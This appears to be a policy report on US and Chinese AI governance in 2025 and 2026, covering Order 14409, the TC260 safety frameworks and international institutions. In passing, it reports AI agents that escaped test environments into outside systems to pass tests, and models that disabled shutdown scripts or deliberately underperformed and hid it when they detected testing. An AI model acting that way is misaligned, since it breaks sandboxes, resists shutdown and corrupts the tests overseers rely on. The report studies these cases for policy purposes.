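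There are decent reasons to classify a test of hacking ability. A published list of tasks would tell attackers what the government considers feasible, and developers could train their models to pass the test, or to fail it if they wanted to avoid review. These reasons apply much less to the rules on confidentiality or the choice of partners. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

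Companies have nonetheless been cooperating, and some began before the framework existed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, according to Forlini. This is evidence that voluntary review can work with large companies that want good relations with Washington. It is hard to judge how thorough the reviews were because neither the tests nor the results are public. In September, Trump added the voluntary safety pact with the industry.

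### "Leave it exactly where it is"

On September 14, when the framework was six weeks old, President Trump appeared to dismiss the need for any of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with much of it. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers.

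Ten days later, before meeting Xi Jinping, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). On September 26 he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

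Bessent's statements had a different tone. In a September interview, he said that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield", and that they were responsible for what they built and "can slow down any time they want to", according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. In prepared remarks on November 10, he said he expected to exchange methods with China for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times (2026), in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had already concluded in September that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy did not fully match.

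The government's formal position is Order 14409, since a signed order outranks a social media post. Under the order, the government treats advanced hacking ability as a national security matter and wants to see models with that ability early, but does not require anyone to show them. Trump has not withdrawn any part of the order. Taken literally, "leave it exactly where it is" would also keep the order in place.

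Much of the apparent conflict then disappears. Both men oppose new mandatory rules for developers. CAISI and the NSA were already doing the kind of pre-release testing Bessent described, with companies' consent. Even the line about the Justice Department has some basis in the order, since section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Criminal law is limited as a guardrail, though, because prosecutors generally act after the damage and the main federal hacking law generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test system and into the database of another company, Hugging Face, to pass the test. According to Pringle, Bessent called this the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", but it would be hard to convict a manager of intending something the agents did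 unprompted.

The administration is divided over whether AI is dangerous and whether to engage with China. Trump has called the warnings a hoax, but he signed an order in June acknowledging "new national security considerations," and the government has acted on them in a way that harmed one company. Officials cannot easily ask Congress for money or developers for patience if the president says the danger is invented. Trump also said in September that he "would rather not integrate" with a country the United States was beating, while Bessent was arranging a dialogue with China.

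NSPM-11 requires AI systems used in national security work to be controllable, but none of Trump's orders since 2025 requires private developers to keep human judgment in command of their systems. Bessent's phrase about human control was therefore an expectation, rather than a requirement, for commercial AI.

Trump's remarks are a better guide to what Washington will do than their legal standing suggests. He called off the May order hours before he was due to sign it, and he could revoke the June one just as abruptly. His posts are good evidence of what he will refuse, above all anything that looks like a restriction on AI development, but poor evidence of what his agencies are doing in the meantime. The export controls on Anthropic were about as strong a restriction as any government has placed on a released model, and in September Trump boasted of having stopped the company "from doing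 bad, or potentially bad" things.

### Speed as a security goal

The administration argues for speed partly on safety grounds. If China built the most capable models first, the United States would face stronger cyberattacks with weaker defenses, and Beijing would choose the safeguards on those models. In Order 14409, Trump promised to deploy the "best and most secure technology" rapidly against any threat. Mythos strengthened this argument somewhat, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to whoever has it first. An American hospital, for example, is better off if its own staff find a flaw before attackers do.

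If Bessent's estimate is right and the United States was three to six months ahead in April 2026, a 90-day review could in theory use up between half and all of that lead, and a 30-day review between a sixth and a third. This helps explain why industry wanted the shorter period.

But while officials test a finished model, its developer can keep using it internally and training its successor, so a delayed release mostly means lost revenue and customers. The speed argument is therefore much stronger against a slowdown in research, which Amodei had proposed, than against a month of testing. Early defensive use is a better argument for releasing a model in stages than for releasing it quickly, and the trusted-partner provision is meant to allow staged release.

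Trump also tends to overstate the American lead, which weakens his case for haste. If the United States is ahead "by a lot", as he says, it has time for a few weeks of caution. The case for haste depends on Bessent's smaller estimate of the lead.

The other reason is economic. According to the Associated Press, AI construction accounted for a large share of the country's growth during Trump's second term. Stocks slipped on the morning of his September 14 posts at the prospect of a slower buildout. "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" he wrote. Economic growth is a legitimate concern for a president, but it has little to do with security.

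### When a company declines

Critics of Order 14409 mostly accept that the government should test models, but they object that a voluntary system depends on companies agreeing to a review when they have the strongest reasons to refuse. A developer with a safe model and no close rival loses little by waiting 30 days. Developers that are running out of money, or whose own tests have found something alarming, have more to lose from a review, and officials most need to see those developers' models.

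The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the system could leave gaps: a major developer might stay out, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The criteria are already partly too narrow because they are restricted to hacking. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that the leaked parts of the framework do not seem to address many core safety concerns. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust institutions about AI's most consequential outputs without verifiable evidence.

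The Next Web makes nearly the opposite objection. It argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a government preview amount to a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Both criticisms can be right because they apply to different companies. A large developer with federal contracts and foreign customers will find it hard to refuse, especially after June. A small developer that plans to publish its model's weights may feel free to ignore the framework, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

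Making the release review mandatory would fix only part of this problem. The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, and a review tied to release comes too late to prevent harm during a developer's own experiments. A better rule would cover how companies contain powerful models during training and testing. Biden's order at least required companies to report on the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting their training, but Order 14409 has no equivalent requirement.

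Bessent answers the critics by pointing to liability. Companies that know they will pay for the damage have a reason to be careful, and he is right that a liability shield would weaken it. For an ordinary data breach, liability is a reasonable substitute for regulation, but it is a poor one for the case he raised, a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event", because no one would survive to sue. The threat of damages also stops growing once the possible harm exceeds what a company is worth, because the company cannot pay more than that. Each company is free to slow down, as Bessent says, but one that does so alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. Altman asked the government to help with coordination between countries, which no company can arrange by itself.

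### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their quickest option is oversight. Committees can demand the unpublished framework, question the NSA about its threshold in closed session, and ask why CAISI stopped publishing. None of this requires Trump's agreement, though the administration could resist and delay.

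Congress can also use funding to exert influence. Order 14409 relies on existing funds, and the Treasury Department did not specifically request 2027 funding for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it is supposed to run, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress could fund the clearinghouse on conditions, such as regular public reports.

A binding duty to test models before release would need a statute. Two proposals were circulating in 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. Neither carries over to the new Congress, so members would have to introduce both there. Each would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

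Trump might sign a bill imposing duties on frontier developers if it also set a national rule displacing state laws, which he has wanted since December 2025. A later president could not revoke those duties by executive order. Their effect on safety would depend on whether they were stronger than the state duties they replaced.

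## Chinese principles on controllable AI, 2025 and 2026

In September 2024, a technical committee's guidance listed AI escaping human control last among 26 risks. Less than two years later, Xi Jinping raised that risk in a speech to foreign leaders in Shanghai. Chinese regulators who worried about loss of control (失控) could now quote him, though Chinese policy was still mostly about growth. In late 2025, Sheehan and Singer had judged that Beijing gave opportunities more weight than risks in both rhetoric and practice.

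### Planning for an AI emergency

The more extreme risks entered government texts partly through emergency planning. In February 2025 China released a new National Emergency Response Plan, which listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that the authorities were seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI. That may be right, but the plan also lists network data security, and an "AI security incident" could be as ordinary as a large data leak.

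At the Politburo study session that April, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. China's Emergency Response Law already divided the handling of a disaster into four phases: preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, applied the same phases to generative AI in a draft guide in December 2024, four months before Xi spoke, and issued the final version in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also recommends that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

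Scientists may have had some influence here. In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Lan Xue signed an international statement urging governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the two men's circle may be shaping the leadership's thinking. The timing fits, but the Chinese government has had a unified emergency system since the early 2000s, so Xi's advisers could easily have adopted its vocabulary on their own.

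In October 2025 China's legislature amended the 2016 Cybersecurity Law to add language on monitoring and assessing AI's risks and overseeing its security. Legally, the amendment ranks above any ministry rule or committee framework. It is useful mainly to ministries, which need a legal basis like this before they can impose further obligations on companies.

Xi spoke about loss of control at another Politburo study session in January 2026, but the subject was future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's forum. She knows of no occasion before July when he applied the phrase to AI in particular.

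### Xi's speech of July 17, 2026

Xi gave the opening address at the World AI Conference in person on July 17, and the state published the full text. Until then, outsiders had known his fullest remarks on AI only from official summaries of closed meetings. The English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), begins with four questions: how people should get along with machines that think, how to keep decisions safe when algorithms take part in them, how governance can keep up with ethical problems, and how everyone can benefit while the divide between countries widens.

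The meaning of the second question again depends on how *anquan* is translated. In the official English, Xi asks how to ensure "security". The newsletter Sinocism's bilingual version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety", which makes the question sound much more like one an AI safety researcher would ask.

Xi then offered four observations. The first, on growth, was that countries should encourage open-source technology, share what they develop, and use AI to upgrade old industries and build new ones. The second was about risk. The third was that AI should not erode the differences between civilizations and that people should shape its values with "humanity's common values". This resembles what researchers call alignment, but Xi was discussing cultural diversity, and a model could represent every culture fairly and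 still ignore an order to shut down. The fourth, on global governance, called for a role for the United Nations, help for poorer countries, and common rules "at an early date". Xi also welcomed the founding of WAICO, China's new international AI organization.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing in the forum, was struck by how prominently Xi placed the risks. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it as a formality in a list of governance topics. Xi put it second of four topics, ahead of culture and global governance, and gave more specific instructions on it than on either of those.

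#### Inherent and secondary risks

Under his second observation, Xi asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). These are TC260's terms. The committee's first framework covered inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from how people use it. In 2025 the committee added secondary risks (also translated as "derivative"), which are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs or heavy demand for electricity and water. Xi did not name application risks, but he covered misuse a sentence later.

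Arcesati thinks the word "inherent" could be a sign that Xi worries about flaws in how developers design models. This is weak evidence, because TC260's inherent risks also include badly labeled training data and a cutoff of foreign chips. An official could use the word without having thought about models not following instructions.

Xi next called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would be "always under human control". He had given Chinese officials much the same list in April 2025 and was now recommending it to every country. Early warning requires somebody to measure what models can do and decide beforehand which results should trigger a warning. Zhang and colleagues argue that this part of China's system is underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to precautions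 that take effect when a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous ability. They compare such measures to fire-resistant buildings, and emergency measures after the event to fire escapes.

#### The sentence about national security

Right after the passage on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but Chinese officials had complained for years about American chip controls, and most of the audience would have made the connection. Together, the two passages also give Chinese diplomats a response to a possible American argument. If an American official said that Chinese laboratories should not have the best chips until they could show that their models were under control, a Chinese diplomat could reply that Xi supports human control but rejects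 using it to justify chip restrictions.

Xi did not define overstretching. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, as reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chen may well be right, but he is also making a national security argument about another country's AI, and Xi's sentence contains no test that would allow Chen's argument and exclude Washington's.

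Xi used the words "loss of control" only near the end, when he said that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall" it, but he described no scenario. The official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits this line but keeps the lines on human control and national security. The ministry cut much else for length, so the omission probably means little, though anyone who relied on the summary would have missed the phrase that Arcesati singled out as new.

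### Framework 2.0

TC260 had been more explicit than Xi for some time. It released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and explained in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation". According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), this referred to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to small open models that almost anyone can run.

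Framework 2.0 added a way to grade risk. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, an assessor assigns a system one of five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A model that recommends films to a few hundred people would presumably rank near the bottom, but the same model might rank near the top if it ran a regional power grid. Sheehan and Singer called the scheme "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt it, and within ten days invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading.

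TC260 also added a fifth principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), to the four in version 1.0. The committee had already said in 2024 that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025 it added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence larger than anyone expected, after which AI might be "vying with humanity for control". Testers have a chance to notice the danger building up if a model's abilities grow gradually, but a sudden leap could come between one test and the next.

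The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then published commentaries by Chinese experts on its website. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that the new principle was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. These are scholars' interpretations, which TC260 did not have to adopt, but the CAC is unlikely to have published interpretations it found embarrassing.

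In an annex on trustworthy AI, TC260 first says that developers and operators should set up a system of control at "critical stages" so that people keep the final decision. It didn't specify which stages are critical, and deciding this is most of the difficulty for an agent that takes thousands of small actions a day. For extreme situations, the committee suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control", meaning a reliable off switch.

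TC260's remedies were more definite for weapons of mass destruction than for open models. It told developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. For open models, which criminals can retrain for their own purposes, it recommended little more than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, but note that no earlier official Chinese discussion of the risks of open models had carried this much authority.

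### Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, two months after Xi's speech, and borrowed heavily from the speech. The release notice on the state news agency's website, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), gives the guiding principle as 强化风险意识、确保安全可控, roughly "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability", which is also the heading of Xi's second observation. In the framework's preface, the committee promises to look for the right answers to Xi's four questions. It also rewrote the principle on loss of control, which now ends with his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and with his aim that AI should always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

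The rest of the text draws less on Xi. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend that includes 自我递归提升 ("recursive self-improvement" in the official English quoted by MIRI), in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. The committee writes that whether its speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control "demands attention and vigilance". In 2025 the sudden leap was a possibility that no one could rule out, but a year later the committee described a process that it believed had begun.

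Aspects of the danger also now appear in the preface and in all three groups of risks, whereas previously it appeared only at the end of a list.

| Chinese text | Meaning | Where TC260 puts it |
|---|---|---|
| 自我递归提升 | Recursive self-improvement | Preface |
| 主动欺骗评测人员 | Actively deceiving evaluators | Inherent risks, under models |
| 隐藏真实能力 | Hiding true abilities | Inherent risks, under models |
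| 拒绝用户指令 | Refusing users' instructions | Inherent risks, under models |
| 自发生成网络攻击意图 | Spontaneously forming an intent to launch a cyberattack | Application risks, under cybersecurity |
| 脱离人类控制 | Escaping human control | Secondary risks |

The fifth phrase comes from a passage about an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. While working on a legitimate task, the agent breaks the rules and decides to attack another system without being told to. The scenario involves neither a criminal nor an AI that seeks power. Engineers who work on alignment would recognize the problem, though TC260 treats it as a cybersecurity issue.

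In a box on unexpected autonomous behavior, TC260 describes cases from industry reports. One model, told to shut down, kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Another detected that it was being tested, deliberately did worse, and disguised what it had done. A third broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to improve its score. This last case closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. The committee does not name the models or their developers, and it says only a few models have behaved this way.

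These cases are a problem for the 2025 advice, because one-click control works only if the model does not interfere with it. TC260 acknowledges that such behavior poses new challenges to whether people can interrupt an AI system (可中断性) and to whether safety tests are valid. A regulator who relies on pre-release tests has a serious problem if the model can detect that it is being tested.

TC260 was fairly even-handed on open and closed models. It criticized closed models because their makers alone design the safeguards, with rules that outsiders can't easily audit. Users of open models may remove the safeguards, and no developer can repair every copy. But the committee did not propose restricting open release. It still calls promoting innovation the first priority (第一要务) and still lists export controls by "certain countries" among the inherent risks, under supply chains.

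#### How much force the frameworks have

None of the three versions is binding on companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products. Companies can't be fined for ignoring it, but its possible use by regulators gives them a reason to read it.

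Sheehan and Singer compare the frameworks with NIST's voluntary guidance in the United States, and expect China to turn its version into standards and rules much faster. There is some evidence for this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 the standards on labeling AI-generated content were in effect. Labeling is a relatively easy case, though, because an inspector can see whether a video has a label. Nobody yet has a dependable test for whether a model would resist shutdown.

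### What companies have to do

The strongest legal duties still come from the Interim Measures of 2023, which require providers of public chatbots to register them and pass a security assessment before launch. The standard that specifies the tests covers content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues, who otherwise think well of the system, say that its measures mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risks. A model that never criticizes the Party could in principle satisfy the rules even if it would disable its own shutdown script.

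Officials have acknowledged some of the gaps. After version 3.0 was released, Wang Zhiwei, of a CAC technical center that helped draft it, said that China urgently needed routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Wang's remarks appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of state radio. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of another institute that worked on the framework, said that China had built a system combining companies' own assessments, outside verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Both statements can be right if the system has been formally established but still lacks the tests it is meant to run.

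In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents, under which developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behavior. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. If an agent booking a trip started to cancel a hotel reservation to save money, for example, the user should be able to overrule it, and the developer should be able to stop it and undo the damage. These measures are more practical than anything in Xi's speech, but they control one task at a time and would help much less against a model that had copied itself to a server abroad.

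Another worry is that companion chatbots will come to control their users. TC260 warned in version 2.0 that people may become emotionally dependent on humanlike products, which can then shape their behavior. Version 3.0 extends the warning to robots that provide care or company, and lists manipulation and psychological harm among the dangers.

A general AI law might combine these pieces. China's legislators had not passed one, but Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI affairs, said at a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

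### CnAISDA

China's counterpart to the US and British government bodies assigned to test frontier models is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which reverses the English order by putting development before safety. The Chinese name is also more accurate, because CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency.

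CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest interviewed dozens of people for their 2025 study and concluded that its main job was to represent China in conversations abroad and advise the government. It did not test models itself. Its leaders said the government supported it, which the researchers found credible, but the exact relationship was unclear. The arrangement also spared China's leadership from choosing between institutions in Beijing and Shanghai that both wanted to become the national institute.

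Some CnAISDA members test models. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, examined fifteen Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often amateurs could get complete attack code from them. CnAISDA has also taken on a small domestic role since its launch. In July 2025, it convened a session where companies updated a set of voluntary safety commitments, and five companies signed that had not joined the original version. The new version calls for signatories to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" more thoroughly. These activities do not give CnAISDA the power to see a model before release.

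CnAISDA's best asset is probably its people, who include Xue and Yao. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Singer and colleagues think such experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but suspect that the government backed them mostly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. Foreign officials who meet CnAISDA may therefore overestimate how worried the government is.

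### What does Beijing mean by control?

Arcesati is the most doubtful of the analysts who discussed Xi's speech in the DigiChina forum. She thinks neither the speech nor other policy signals make it clear that China's leaders worry about alignment as international safety researchers understand it. She points to an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech. It suggests a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgment and power in a world full of AI. TC260's concern about companion chatbots fits this reading, as does its warning in version 2.0 that reliance on AI could weaken people's capacity for independent learning and research. Sheehan and Singer add that if AI escaped human control, it would escape the Party's control too.

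Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful" change. While Chinese models were well behind, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate applications. Now that the models are near the frontier, China has to deal with that problem itself, and the government also wants to look responsible to the countries where Chinese companies hope to sell. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

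The dates support only part of Lu's account. TC260 described AI seizing power in September 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025, so the drafters did not wait for Chinese models to catch up. The leader's attention came after R1, as Lu's account would predict. The underlying point became harder to dismiss in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

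Version 3.0, published after these comments, partly answers Arcesati's doubt. It describes models deceiving their evaluators and disabling shutdown scripts, so the committee clearly understands the alignment problem, whatever term it uses. The committee wrote it under the guidance of China's main internet regulator, but it is unclear whether more senior officials share the concern. Xi has approved the words "loss of control" but has never said publicly what he thinks would cause it.

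Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects China to tighten its rules while continuing to support open-source AI. She thinks the most likely changes are more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Beijing has strong reasons to keep supporting open models, because they win foreign users who may come to depend on Chinese technology. But tighter rules and open release will be hard to combine for the most capable models, because regulators cannot reverse an open release if a later test finds a dangerous ability.

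Media reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that Beijing was considering limits on access to some Chinese open models. Arcesati cautions that the motive could be fear of losing technology to foreigners and have nothing to do with alignment. The details of any limits would help to show the motive. For example, a rule that kept foreigners out but let any Chinese company download the weights would protect know-how but do little about loss of control, because a model can escape from a Chinese server as easily as from an American one.

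## Disagreement over international AI institutions, 2025 and 2026

Washington and Beijing both call for safe AI, but since early 2025 their sharpest difference of principle has been over who may set safety requirements for everyone else. China wants the United Nations at the center of AI governance, with a say for every country. The Trump administration wants governments to regulate AI at home, and abroad it prefers to work with partners it chooses.

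### Paris, February 2025

France and India hosted the third international AI summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. More than 50 countries, including China, signed its closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not.

The signatories called for wider access to AI, less concentrated markets, lower environmental costs and more help for developing countries. They also recommitted to setting up two UN bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance. Safety took up one short paragraph, in which they praised the Bletchley summit and its 2024 successor in Seoul and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", diplomats' term for problems such as disinformation. They did not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm.

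China had little reason to reject the statement. It favors open models and aid to poorer countries, both of which Xi had proposed in 2023, and lists China's World AI Conference among the year's milestones. China had already accepted human rights language like the statement's at UNESCO and Bletchley.

Vice President Vance declined to sign, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. In his speech to the summit, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would protect the companies that already dominate the industry. He complained that European privacy law costs small firms so much that some block European users. He said he would accept international rules if they helped companies build AI, but America would not accept foreign governments "tightening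 the screws" on its technology companies. He also said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

Vance's speech largely explains the American refusal to sign. He objected to governments policing "so-called misinformation", which is close to what the signatories had promised to keep working on. But the Paris statement contained no regulation that could have slowed an American company, so he was objecting mostly to the kind of policy it favored. Britain refused because its government thought the text was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security.

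### Two plans in one week

In July 2025 the US and Chinese governments each published a plan for international AI policy. The White House released its plan first, as the third part of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three days later, China presented its own at the Shanghai conference, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

The tenth of the Chinese plan's 13 points covers safety. It calls on countries to assess risks promptly, manage AI systems by category and level of risk, build a system for testing them, share information about threats and develop emergency responses. It also calls for more interpretable AI and for ways to trace AI services, so that misuse is easier to detect. The aim is a "widely recognized safety governance framework", but the plan does not specify who would have to recognize it.

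Several other points also bear on safety:

- **Point 5** asks for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. It also supports the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, an exception that any government could use to hold something back.
- **Point 8** gives a role in standards to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and to two other international standards bodies.
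- **Point 9** calls for regular safety assessments of AI in public services such as health care and transport.
- **Point 12** suggests platforms for "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, as a form of help for developing countries.

Mutual recognition may be the most consequential of these. A regulator in Nairobi could accept a model that a Chinese laboratory had already tested, which would save a country with few experts a lot of work. But the regulator would also be accepting the laboratory's idea of safety, and Chinese tests cover political content.

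The plan's introduction uses the word "controllability" twice, but the plan leaves out the 2023 Initiative's line about keeping AI under human control. A year before Xi's Shanghai speech, China's message to other countries was still mostly about access.

The White House was more specific about dangers. It wanted to test how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and for making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also proposed requiring every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Officials would enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises, and would encourage allies to do the same. The Chinese plan has no safety measure as concrete.

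Most of the American plan's international section, however, is about keeping technology away from adversaries. The White House wanted to explore using location features on advanced chips to check that they had not reached "countries of concern", and proposed new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. It also wanted allies to adopt American controls and not "backfill", meaning sell China what the United States withholds. If allies did backfill, the plan called for using secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology.

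| | Chinese plan | American plan |
|---|---|---|
| Where governments should work together | The UN, as the "main channel" | Groups of like-minded countries |
| Existing international bodies | Support them and the two new UN bodies | Use them to counter authoritarian influence |
| Safety tests | Platforms for recognizing one another's results | American officials test American and foreign models |
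| Advanced technology | Fewer barriers | Exports to allies, none to adversaries |
| Other countries | Recipients of training, infrastructure and joint laboratories | Buyers of American AI, and partners in enforcement |

Just Security notes that the Chinese plan names no other country. Its tone is therefore much friendlier than the American plan's, though its call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" was plainly about American policy. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, the American plan presents partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into compliance. That is a little harsh, since the plan also offers allies the full range of American AI products, but the plan has very little on what a poor country might need.

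### New Delhi, the UN panel and the G20

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time both the United States and China endorsed the voluntary closing declaration, along with more than 80 other governments and organizations. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, nonetheless told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible because the administration objects to international authority over American companies, and the declaration created none.

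The United States applied the same principle at the UN, though the bodies at issue there had little authority. In August 2025 the General Assembly had set terms for the two bodies mentioned in Paris. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses AI's risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss policy. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favor of the panel, with only the United States and Paraguay voting no, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia. The Global Dialogue held its first session in July, and the next is planned for New York in 2027, according to the resolution quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

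The G20 suits Washington better because the country that chairs it sets the agenda. The United States chaired it in 2026, and governments met on innovation that year under American themes that included cutting regulatory burdens and pioneering new technologies. Washington had also announced that it would not invite South Africa, which became a founding member of China's new organization in July 2026.

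### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Before the signing, Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) described Beijing as moving from building infrastructure abroad toward reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance.

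Eight more countries joined within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Iran, Vietnam, Kenya and Ethiopia, and three European countries: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that nearly half the world's population lives in member countries, but more than a third of those people live in China.

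The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and every EU country stayed out. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico did too, which is more surprising because the organization is aimed at developing countries. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister attended the conference.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI and has four purposes: making human-centered AI available to all, creating a fair environment for its development, closing the gap between countries, and addressing AI's risks. The organization's functions mostly serve the first three. It is to match suppliers with buyers, train people, encourage open-source development, and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let it inspect a model or order a company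 to stop.

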